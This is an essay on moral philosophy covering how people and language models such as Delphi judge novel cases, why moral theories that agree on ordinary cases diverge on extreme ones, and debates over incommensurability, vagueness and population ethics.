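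Peterson derives the distances between cases from people's answers instead of choosing features and scales by hand. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asked several hundred professional philosophers and undergraduates to estimate how morally similar pairs of cases about technology were, and to say which of five principles applied to each case. In his version, a paradigm case represents each principle, such as fairness or precaution, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. Peterson claims that his five principles are necessary and together sufficient for every ethical question about technology. A reviewer objects, in *Martin Peterson*, that four or six principles would divide the space just as completely.

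Asking people how far apart two cases are is better than inventing the distances, but their answers already depend on their moral judgements. A person who thinks privacy hardly matters, for example, will rate the replica as close to the play. The method is probably most useful for finding where people disagree, since two people who reach different verdicts can compare their ratings and see which pair of cases they rated differently.

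### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People also deal with new cases by asking "what if everybody did that?" Taken literally, this test would make it wrong to become a dentist, because if everyone did, nobody would grow food. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, think people are asking what would happen if everyone felt *free* to do it. Most people don't want to be dentists, so that freedom is harmless.

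They turned this into a formula for the probability that someone judges an act acceptable:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, *U*(*n*) is how well things would go if they all did it, and *U*(0) is how well things would go if nobody did. τ sets how strongly the difference between *U*(*n*) and *U*(0) affects the judgement, and β sets any general leaning towards permitting or forbidding. If β is 0, the probability is 50% when *U*(*n*) equals *U*(0), and about 12% when τ is 1 and *U*(*n*) is 2 units lower than *U*(0).

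Levine and colleagues tested the formula with acts that are harmless when one person does them but harmful when many do. In their main story, 20 people are on a fishing holiday at a lake when a new hook goes on sale that catches far more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that no one else will. In one version, the other 19 aren't interested in it. In the other version, they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

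John's act has the same consequences in both versions, and no rule forbids it. Yet 76% of participants thought it acceptable when the other fishers were not interested in using the hook, and only 44% did when they were. The results cover 608 people, after the researchers excluded nearly 400 for failing control questions. Perhaps participants took the others' restraint as a sign of an unwritten rule against the hook. So in a second experiment, with 250 people, the other fishers always wanted to use the hook but refrained out of loyalty to traditional methods. The versions differed only in whether heavy use would destroy the fish. When it would, 51% found John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when it would not.

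On one common interpretation of Kant, an act fails his test if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone did it, as using the hook would. In another experiment, the researchers changed the story so that John runs a tour boat and wants to use a profitable new motor oil, which would kill the fish if all the fishers used it too. His own business would not suffer. Participants were still less accepting of his plan when the fishers were interested in the oil, at 42% compared with 71%. They seem to have been thinking about everybody's welfare, not about whether John's plan undermined itself.

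However, most people did not reason like this. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant about six numbers of interested fishers, 55% called John's act acceptable every time and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish would begin to die. The researchers also told similar stories to children aged 4 to 11. In one, a boy wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. Children were more likely to permit this when no one else wanted a stone. But of those who heard two stories, about 79% gave the same answer to both, while 26 children changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

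Kripke's problem applies here too. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule he is following could be "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may use the hook" or "everybody may use the hook on 17 July". The fish would die if people acted on the first rule, but not if they acted on the second. Levine and colleagues raise this question and leave it open. Kantians have long faced the same difficulty, because an agent can describe what she is doing in such detail that her maxim applies only to her. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* warns against including context in a maxim because people could tailor the maxim to get the verdict they want. But leaving out all context can't be right either, because sometimes a person has to break a promise to save a life.

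### What would the people affected agree to?

Contractualists hold that the right principles are those that people could agree on. In Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) lists three conditions that an objection to a principle must meet. It must be personal, meaning that it concerns how the principle would affect the objector; individual, so that nobody can add up the small complaints of a thousand people; and generic, meaning that anyone in the objector's position would have the same reason. Ruth's grandmother could object that a widow should not have to hear her husband's voice coming from a machine. To decide whether this objection is reasonable, Ruth has to compare it with her own reason for wanting the replica.

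In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked 301 people about 25 situations in which someone wants to skip a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. For example, one customer needs to replace a dropped soup spoon, and another wants to buy a soda. Support for skipping the queue varied by degrees from case to case rather than dividing neatly into permitted and forbidden, and simple rules such as "you may skip it if you don't want the main service" did not predict it. Participants also rated how each act would affect the people in the queue. The rating most closely related to their verdicts was how much worse things would be if everyone in that situation did the same.

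Most people have dropped a spoon, so they may judge a story about one by remembering similar cases. A later study, *When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024), deliberately used stories so strange that participants could not rely on remembered cases. In one, a rich stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property, for instance by painting the house blue, and Hank can't ask the neighbour first. The rule against touching other people's property forbids it. But if the stranger offers a million dollars, the neighbour might well agree to a blue house in return for a share.

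The researchers showed 360 people ten kinds of damage, from a painted mailbox to a demolished house. Each person saw one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a threat to the life of Hank's son. Another 100 people said how much they would want for letting the stranger do each thing to their own property. Participants were more willing to permit the damage when the offer was larger, and less willing when the owner would want more compensation. Many thought Hank should give the neighbour half the money. Still, 59.7% said Hank must refuse in every case they saw.

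These results could also mean that people want the greatest total benefit, or that they care about the neighbour. In the next experiment, Hank has to paint the house of a stranger, Steve, to earn the million, and he has read about a woman, Carol, whose house was repainted by accident. Someone who wanted to do the most good would have Hank take the million and give it to charity. Someone who just cared about people with unwanted paint would have him pay Steve and Carol alike. Of 163 participants, 1.8% chose charity and nobody chose to pay only Carol. Another 42.3% said Hank should pay only Steve, and 41.7% said he should refuse the offer. So in the same unfamiliar case, about as many people kept to the old rule as worked out what the owner would have accepted.

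These experiments show how people judge, but not that they judge well. Ronald Dworkin objected to contractualism on the grounds that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies this objection to imagined bargaining. Steve has not agreed to anything, so it is unclear why an imagined bargain should give Hank permission to paint Steve's house. A contractualist can answer that the bargain is a way for Hank to check that he isn't treating Steve's interests as less important than his own, and isn't meant to bind Steve. This reply seems fair, although it is more convincing if Hank wants to paint Steve's mailbox than if he wants to demolish Steve's house.

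Levine and her colleagues regard rules as a less demanding substitute for imagining a negotiation, which nobody has time to do before every act. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes instructions for a language model based on this idea. The model should apply a few obvious rules, but simulate a negotiation when conditions are unusual and the stakes are at least moderate. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes the underlying psychology, arguing that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use. The approach also depends on noticing that a case is unusual, and the cases that open texture makes dangerous may look ordinary at first.

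### Learning from 1.7 million examples

If people learn right and wrong from examples, a machine might too. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, most of them from educated white Americans. They took the idea from Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's verdicts and look for patterns in them.

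Delphi matched the human verdict on 92.8% of the examples held back from its training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, the strongest of the older general models tested. But these examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the result mostly measures how well Delphi judged familiar kinds of situation. For a harder test, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Adding a detail always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases by the same amount.

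Delphi failed on some unusual questions. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a query it could get wrong but people rarely would. When they tested whether it affirmed basic human rights for 213 groups, it failed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as the poor and the homeless. It also labelled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that an early public version accepted spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and called $15 billion wasteful. Any function must change its verdict somewhere along such a series, but few people would accept a sum as high as $15 million.

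Delphi's mistakes are what we would expect if many patterns fit the training examples and Delphi learned one that differs from ours where there are few examples. To reduce these mistakes, Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi on verdicts for questions it had got wrong, which cut the human-rights failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a version that checks its verdicts against each other and against ten general moral rules based on Bernard Gert's theory. This resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the researchers chose the rules and the system has no way to reject one as mistaken.

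Predicting what people would say is also different from saying what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that Delphi is in effect prescriptive, whatever its makers intended, because it gives a moral verdict on any situation a user describes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the related criticism that Delphi's makers presented it as a future source of moral judgement even though its data came from a narrow group of people.

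Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, later tested general language models on cases of permissible rule-breaking, based on studies like the one about queues. They led a model through the kinds of question that psychologists think people ask themselves, and its predictions of human verdicts beat those of seven existing models by 6.2 percentage points on F1, a standard measure of accuracy. In a more recent comparison, six leading models generally did better than non-experts on the standard ethical vignettes, but the non-experts did better when the researchers wrote new scenarios and buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details. This suggests the models had trouble picking out the relevant facts, which are already picked out in a standard vignette. Models have improved quickly since then, so the weakness may already be smaller.

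Companies that build such models now rely less on lists of rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, keeps firm rules for some high-stakes matters but mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, so that it can apply the reasons to unforeseen situations. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, because it thinks more capable models need judgement where instructions do not cover a case. The constitution gives no special definition of "good". It uses such words in their ordinary sense, whatever that is, and leaves open whether ethics is objective, culturally variable or indeterminate. A model trained on these documents therefore has to extend the ordinary use of "good" to new cases, much as Ruth does, and the reasons it is given also have an open texture, so they do not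 settle every case.

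## Why do moral views that agree on ordinary cases split on extreme ones?

The methods people use for new cases all start from judgements about familiar ones, so they work best when the new case isn't too different. Some possible cases are very different, such as a world in which machines could give people any experience they liked. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued that moral views that agree about everyday life will diverge in cases like these because of the way people learn moral words.

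Alexander begins with happiness. When researchers ask people to rate their lives between the worst possible and the best possible, Scandinavian countries come out happiest. When they ask how much positive emotion people feel, Latin American countries do, and when they ask how meaningful people find their lives, African countries do. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from examples like these. The millionaire has more of everything that might count as happiness, so she can't tell from them whether the word means being satisfied with life or feeling good. If she later hears about a Finn who is satisfied but seldom cheerful, and a Costa Rican who is cheerful but less satisfied, she will probably have an opinion about which is happier. Another child who learned from the same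 examples may disagree.

Alexander thinks people acquire moral views in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and deontologists all say that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But he suggests that if we take each view to its extreme, utilitarians should fill the universe with rats on heroin, and believers should want everyone to sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. The views agree about charity because people fitted them all to the same everyday cases, and a theory that approved of robbing the poor would have few followers. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right about other cases.

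Moral views also disagree about some ordinary cases. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists views on which the world is already a moral catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and people who care about animals point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms.

### How far two measures can diverge

Alexander took his title from *Why the tails come apart* (2015), which Gregory Lewis wrote under the name Thrasymachus. Lewis asks why the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best. He thinks there is a general reason, though practising the serve too much may also harm the rest of their game. If we plot two correlated measures against each other, the points form an ellipse, which has no sharp corner, so the point furthest to the right is not also the highest.

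Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. If ten people are at least four standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average in intelligence, about 430 are at least three above. Only one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so probably none of the ten are, but about ten of the 430 should be. The two scores of each of these people add up to at least 5, while those of a typical member of the most intelligent ten add up to a little over 4. So the richest person is probably very intelligent but not the most intelligent.

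We can apply this to two moral views by treating each as a measure of how good an option is. If both measures are normally distributed and their correlation is *r*, they rank a random pair of options the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. The picture changes if we look only at options that score very high on the first measure:

| Options compared | Correlation | Pairs ranked alike |
|---|---|---|
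| All options | 0.90 | 86% |
| Options more than three standard deviations above average on the first measure | 0.48 | 64% |

Tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement. The correlation falls because the options in the second row score almost equally well on the first measure. Their standard deviation on it is only 0.27, compared with 1 for all options, so the first measure contributes a standard deviation of 0.9 × 0.27 ≈ 0.24 to the second. The part of the second measure unrelated to the first still has a standard deviation of 0.44. The new correlation is therefore 0.24 / √(0.24² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.48.

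These figures are correct for normal distributions, but they may make the problem look milder than it is. An option's expected position on the second measure is its position on the first multiplied by the correlation. (*Why the tails come apart* states this rule for "R-square", but it holds for the correlation itself.) A one-in-a-million option on the first measure, at 4.75 standard deviations, therefore averages about 4.28 on the second, a position that only about nine options in a million exceed. So the best option by one view would still be excellent by the other. Moral views don't seem to behave like this, as Alexander had noted in the essay before one of his readers raised it as an objection. To a religious believer, turning all matter into euphoric nervous tissue is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. Alexander compares moral views instead to a railway map. Trains around San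 Francisco share a track as far as West Oakland, so your choice of line doesn't matter until then, but the Red Line and the Green Line end on opposite sides of the map.

However closely two people's moral judgements correlate over past cases, they can differ by any amount over a new case with a feature that no past case had. Suppose one person judges lives by how pleasant they are. Another does the same, but subtracts 100 points if the life takes place inside a machine that creates false experiences. Nobody has ever lived in such a machine, so the two people have agreed about every life so far, and the correlation between their judgements is exactly 1. They will still disagree by 100 points about the life of the first person who moves into one.

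The blogger Alexey Guzey doubts that measures of happiness agree even in ordinary life. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, he argues that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated, because a meaningful life is a struggle against adversity. His examples are a chief executive who finds the stress almost unbearable but loves creating something, and veterans who both hated and loved the war in Vietnam. If two measures had a correlation of −0.5, for example, they would rank only a third of pairs in the same order, and people who used "happy" for different measures would soon notice that they meant different things.

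His examples are weak evidence of this, partly because people select themselves into such lives. Someone who gets neither pleasure nor meaning from running a company will usually stop, and this can itself produce a negative correlation between the two. If two normally distributed measures correlate at 0.5 in a whole population, they correlate at about −0.49 among people whose combined score is more than two standard deviations above average. Guzey concedes that one can find examples to fit any picture, and concludes that diagrams like Alexander's support nothing. This is a reasonable complaint about the numbers, because nobody has measured the correlation between two moral views, and 0.9 is only an illustration. But the argument about the child doesn't depend on any particular correlation. It assumes only that the examples she learned from don't settle what to say about the Finn.

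### Why searching for the best outcome leads to extreme cases

Most decisions are between a few similar options, where it seldom matters which moral view is right. But someone who searches a million options for the one a given theory ranks highest will choose one that scores nearly five standard deviations above average. New technology makes the choice more extreme by adding options that no one could have considered before. The repugnant conclusion and Ngo's choices between populations of billions come from the same kind of search, in which a theorist looks for what a principle would rank highest if nothing else constrained the choice.

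Theories of wellbeing show how moral views could agree on ordinary cases but split on extreme ones. Hedonists hold that only conscious experience makes a life go well, while others think a good life consists in getting what one wants, or in having goods such as knowledge and friendship. Forethought points out that these theories currently recommend much the same things, because money, education and health help people on any of them. A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the theories. It could make beings that feel constant bliss but have no friends and know nothing, and on some theories a future of such beings would have lost nearly everything of value.

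Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral views to people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. At first, people with different values can agree to cure diseases and end extreme poverty. Once they have done everything they agree on, they may face a choice where pursuing the best future on one view rules out the best future on the other.

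### Would leaving out one value ruin the future?

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it inherits human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them. He would welcome descendants unlike us, even ones whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thinks that a strange and good future will come about only if someone who values it works to create it.

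He supports this with three examples of a powerful mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one:

- A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that doesn't care whether its experiences are real might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without having done either.
- A mind that places no value on consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this is possible.)

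Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that losing a single part of human values could destroy all the value of the future, though he adds that not every such loss would do this. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose loss, even one at a time, would destroy most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that even an intelligent mind would see no mistake in its values, because it would judge any change to them by the values it already had. He also doesn't expect every mind to develop boredom. A mind that is trying to maximise something has reason to explore until it finds a good option, and then to repeat it. He regards the human wish for novelty for its own sake as an accident of our evolution.

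Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that leaving out a value completely is not a small error. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but programs that learn from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. She thinks a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a machine that learned those values from examples would be much less likely to.

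Grace's distinction between a small error and a missing value matters in a simple example. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between happiness, *x*, and discovery, *y*, and the true value of the result is *x* × *y*. The best division is 50 each, which is worth 2,500. An agent that slightly overrates happiness, and maximises *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, will choose 60 and 40, which is worth 2,400, or 96% of the maximum. An agent that leaves out discovery will put everything into happiness, so *y* is 0 and the result is worth nothing.

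But suppose the agent has learned from ordinary lives, in which *x* and *y* are both between 45 and 55. In that range, the rule 51*x* + 49*y* − 2,500 is always within 2% of the true value. An agent that maximises this rule will put all 100 units into happiness, because each unit of happiness scores slightly more than a unit of discovery, and the result is again worth nothing. Grace says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and this seems to be one. Examples of unbalanced lives would expose the error, so the kind of examples the agent learns from matters as well as the number. The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a program that produces typical faces doesn't search for the image with the highest possible score.

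Both results depend on multiplying. If the true value were *x* + *y*, every division of the 100 units would be equally good. Forethought suggests that the value of the future may well be a product of many factors. Similarly, a person's life can go well in every way except for severe depression and still be closer to a typical life than to an exceptionally good one. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. Even a future that beats three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. Only some values seem to combine this way. Discoveries appear to lose all their worth if no one is conscious, but a happy world without jokes would be only somewhat worse. Yudkowsky's examples are convincing partly because he chose values that do combine this way.

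The economist Robin Hanson thinks this type of reasoning proves too much. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we can infer little from an AI's training about what it will want later, and that a future shaped by such an AI would contain little of value. Hanson argues that culture and natural selection will also change our descendants, so by the same reasoning their future would contain little of value too. Yudkowsky could reply that descendants who revised their values by human standards would keep what matters, but that covers only some of the changes, since people's values also shift with wealth, fashion and conquest.

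Grace argues similarly that people alive now would probably still have somewhat different values after long reflection, so a machine whose values fell within the human range should be no worse, on average, than some other human deciding the future. This is reassuring only to someone who would be content with another human deciding. Forethought is not, and thinks one person's ideal future might well lack most of what another person values.

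Such a demanding view conflicts with common intuitions. By Forethought's definition, if a future is less than half as good as the best one, we should prefer to give it up for a coin toss between the best future and extinction. But hardly anyone would choose the coin toss over a future in which a hundred billion people are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. Forethought grants that its conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but argues that views on which such a world is nearly ideal also have serious problems. For example, some imply that a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly perfect one.

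### What to do where the views diverge

The theory that fits our ordinary judgements best may not be a reliable guide to extreme cases, because its rivals fit those judgements about as well. If three theories fit equally well and we have no other evidence, we have no reason to be more than a third confident in any of them when they disagree. There is still some reason to follow a theory when it conflicts with our intuitions, because principles sometimes correct them. Forethought notes that the wrongness of practices such as slavery was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims, and a person who applied a principle of equality consistently might have seen it.

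Following one theory can also mean taking extraordinary risks. If value rises in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, a 0.001% chance of filling the reachable universe with the best possible lives, and a 99.999% chance of extinction, is better than a guaranteed wonderful civilisation in our solar system. Alexander says that only subjectivists like himself have to worry about what theories imply, and that a naturalist can just do what is actually ethical. But a naturalist seems to have reason to worry too, since she still has to find out what is ethical, and ordinary judgements are a large part of her evidence.

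Another response is to distrust every theory in extreme cases. Alexander is drawn to this because his moral sense tells him to follow both the Red Line and the Green Line, and he finds both destinations repugnant. But some extreme cases are clear. Nearly every view condemns filling the universe with people in agony, although nobody has faced that choice. It makes more sense to distrust theories where plausible ones disagree than wherever the numbers are large. Even then, distrusting the theories doesn't settle what to do. One of Alexander's readers imagined a god who has to design an afterlife. Even providing nothing is a choice, and if the god provides harps or feasts, many of the dead will think it chose badly.

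The most cautious response is to act only where the views agree. Another reader recommended this, adding that if your morality implies you should destroy the universe to prevent suffering, you shouldn't. This is good advice for people with ordinary amounts of power. They lose little by curing diseases before deciding whether bliss without friendship is worth having, and they may understand the question better later.

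Forethought argues that the larger questions often have no safe option. Some views condemn keeping things as they are as strongly as any alternative. If people leave other stars alone, some views imply that they waste nearly all the value they could have created, while certain environmentalists would see settling those stars as the catastrophe. Refusing rights to conscious machines could be a terrible injustice, but humans could lose control of their own society if the machines got the vote and greatly outnumbered them.

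Where people can't agree, they may still be able to compromise. *Convergence and Compromise* considers this the most likely way to reach a future that is mostly as good as it could be, if only a narrow range of futures are that good. For example, two groups could split the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach equally, and each use its half as it thought best. This would suit groups that only want as much as possible of different things. It would not satisfy Alexander's religious believer, who could fill one half with hymns but would still object to the other half being filled with euphoric nervous tissue.

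## Which differences between outcomes survive imprecision?

People who hold different moral theories can still agree that one outcome is better than another if it is better on every theory they take seriously. Similarly, someone with an imprecise idea of "better" may be unable to say exactly how much fairness matters compared with welfare, but she can still be sure about many comparisons because the result is the same however she makes her idea precise.

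### A model with two values

Suppose a health minister is comparing four plans for her country's hospitals. She gives each plan one score for the welfare it would produce and another for how fairly it would distribute treatment, and combines them using a weight *w*:

value = *w* × welfare + (1 − *w*) × fairness

She can't justify an exact figure for *w*, but she is sure it should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Each weight in this range is then a permissible way to make "better" precise, and one plan is determinately better than another if it has the higher value at every weight in the range.

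| Plan | Welfare, fairness | Value at *w* = 0.4 | Value at *w* = 0.5 | Value at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| A+ | 10.5, 2 | 5.4 | 6.25 | 7.1 |
| B | 3, 8 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(These letters are not the populations in the mere addition paradox.) A and B both beat C at every weight, so each is determinately better than C. But B beats A at weights below 6/13, or about 0.46, and A beats B at weights above it, so it is indeterminate which of the two is better. A+ is plan A with half a unit more welfare. It is determinately better than A, but B still beats it at a weight of 0.4, so it is also indeterminate whether A+ or B is better.

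The minister has to compare the plans weight by weight to see that A+ always scores higher, by between 0.2 and 0.3. The ranges of values don't show this because they overlap, with A's value between 5.2 and 6.8 and A+'s between 5.4 and 7.1. A reaches 6.8 only at a weight of 0.6, where A+ scores 7.1.

She can also work out how large an advantage has to be. The lowest permissible weight on welfare is 0.4, which makes a unit of fairness count 1.5 times as much as a unit of welfare. A plan with more welfare and less fairness is therefore determinately better only if it gains more than 1.5 units of welfare for each unit of fairness it loses. A has 6 fewer units of fairness than B, so it would need a lead of more than 9 units of welfare, but it leads by only 7. Its welfare score would have to be above 12. If the permissible weights ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the score would have to be above 57.

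### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have used cases like A+ to argue that two outcomes can fail to be ranked without being equally good:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B.
3. A+ is better than A but not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) suggests that a career as a fairly successful writer might be no worse than a career as a doctor, which might be no worse than a career as a slightly more successful writer. Yet the first career is clearly worse than the last. According to Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, Joseph Raz turned this pattern into a test in 1986. He called two options incommensurable if neither was better than the other and one could be improved without becoming better than the other.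 He also called them incomparable, but other philosophers use these words for different things. Here, two outcomes are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good.

The first step is open to doubt. If the minister's word "better" is vague, and each weight is one way of making it precise, then at every weight except 6/13 one plan or the other is better, so "neither is better" is not determinately true. The argument then shows only that A and B are not determinately equal, a much weaker conclusion.

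### Three readings of the same table

Someone who believes in incommensurability can keep the first step by interpreting the weights differently. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) draws its model of value relations from the idea that to be good is to be fitting to favour. On this approach, each weight corresponds to a preference that a reasonable person may have, and one plan is better than another only if everyone ought to prefer it. Since people may reasonably prefer either A or B, the claims that A is better and that B is better are both simply false.

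Ruth Chang thinks that such options stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) defends this with the small-improvement argument and the chaining argument, the latter of which is meant to show that the options are comparable. Parfit illustrates a similar idea with Bach and Einstein. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists. If one of these scientists improved in small steps, it is hard to believe that any single step could make him impossible to compare with Bach. So he should still be comparable with Bach when he is as good as Einstein, although neither need be the greater genius and they would not be exactly equal.

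This reasoning resembles the sorites paradox, in which small harmless steps lead to a false conclusion. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the chaining argument works only because "is comparable with" is vague. If so, the fact that no particular step seems to end comparability is poor evidence that none does.

In her chapter of the book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Chang gives a separate argument that hard comparisons are not cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter by stipulating that he is. But suppose a primary school teacher can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, and stipulates that Timmy's is. How the paintings compare is still an open question. Chang calls what remains open after the stipulation "resolutional remainder", and denies that vagueness could explain it.

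This is a good objection to treating the comparison as merely verbal, but it doesn't clearly support parity. Nobody would settle how many lives must be at stake before we may kill one person to save them by stipulating 1,000, and that looks like a case of vagueness. Perhaps stipulation fails whenever a question matters for what we ought to value or do, whether or not the options are on a par. Chang replies that anyone who says this must explain why moral vagueness behaves so differently from other vagueness, and what vagueness would then add to the explanation.

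Vagueness and incommensurability seem to be different ideas. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, points out that there may be no exact day on which it becomes wrong to destroy an embryo, even though no two values conflict in that case. He adds that incommensurability usually has vague boundaries. If we imagine versions of Michelangelo who are less and less creative, some will be clearly less creative than Mozart, but there seems to be no exact point at which this becomes true.

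### Broome's collapsing argument

John Broome tried to use those vague edges to prove that "better" is vague and that nothing is incommensurable in the stricter sense. Suppose we raise the fairness of plan B from 8 to 12.6. If 0.6 is the highest permissible weight on welfare, the improved B is better than A at every permissible weight. If 0.61 is also permissible, A is better at that weight, and a believer in incommensurability will say that neither plan is better overall. Since the edge of the range is presumably vague, it is indeterminate whether the improved B is better than A. But it is definitely false that A is better than the improved B.

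Broome found this combination suspicious because the improved B has a stronger claim than A to being better, and he thought this should be enough to make it better. His collapsing principle is that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. This implies that the improved B is definitely better than A, which contradicts what we have just said. So a region in which definitely neither plan was better would need perfectly sharp edges, and Broome concluded that there is no such region.

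Erik Carlson called the collapsing principle dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004). Luke Elson later produced a counterexample, which Broome now accepts. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays, but has no preference among large countries or among those that are not large. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland, so the collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better. But France can be better only by being large, so it would have to be definitely large, which contradicts its being a borderline case.

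Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, holds that the principle is consistent with borderline cases but still implausible. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, try to rescue Broome's argument with a weaker rule, on which Y need only be definitely better than X or equally good. The holiday example doesn't refute that rule, but Broome sees no reason to believe it once the original has failed.

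Without using the collapsing principle, Elson argues in *Incommensurability as vagueness* that hard comparisons are vague. Broome now relies more on the idea that comparisons come in degrees. In the minister's model, B beats A at weights up to 0.46 but beats A+ only up to 0.44, so it is closer to beating A than to beating A+. Vagueness explains this easily, because "B is better than A" is true on more precisifications than "B is better than A+". But someone who believes in incommensurability can count permissible preferences in the same way, and Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz do describe one outcome as "almost better" than another. The dispute therefore seems unresolved. It affects what the minister should say about A and B, but on all three readings A+ is better than A and C is worse than either.

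### Adding a billion people

A comparison can remain unclear even when a lot is at stake. Suppose a policy would add a billion people to the world, each with a welfare of 10, and affect nobody else. Whether this makes the world better depends on the *critical level*, the level of welfare above which an added life counts as good. If the critical level is *c*, adding these people has a value of 1 billion × (10 − *c*). If any level from 0 to 20 is permissible, that value ranges from plus 10 billion to minus 10 billion, and nothing settles whether the policy is very good or very bad.

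Yet a much smaller difference may be determinate. If a second policy would add the same number of people at a welfare of 11, it is better than the first by a billion at every critical level, because the *c* we subtract for each person is the same under both policies and cancels out.

The wide range comes from a common conviction, which Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". In Broome's example, economists count the lives that a safer road saves, but not the children and grandchildren the survivors will have, who will eventually far outnumber the people saved. Most people don't regard this as an oversight. They think it bad to create someone whose life is full of suffering, and perhaps good to create someone with a superb life, but they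 are neutral about a wide range of lives in between.

"Neutral" can't mean that the world is equally good with or without the extra person. If adding her at 10 left the world equally good, and so did adding her at 12, the world would be equally good whether she had 10 or 12. But it is better if she has 12, because she is better off and nobody is worse off. So there is at most one level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good. Broome (2000) suggests in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* that there may be a single such level whose position is very vague. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson instead use a range of critical levels and call one population better only if it has the higher value at every level in the range. Either way, adding the billion people is neither determinately good nor determinately bad.

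### Greedy neutrality

Suppose the policy also makes a billion existing people worse off by 5 units each. This loss of 5 billion should make the whole package bad if adding people is neutral. But the package's value ranges from minus 15 billion to plus 5 billion, so it is indeterminate whether it is bad. If the existing people each gain 5 units instead, the value ranges from minus 5 billion to plus 15 billion, so it is indeterminate whether the package is good. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel definite goods and harms that have nothing to do with the new people.

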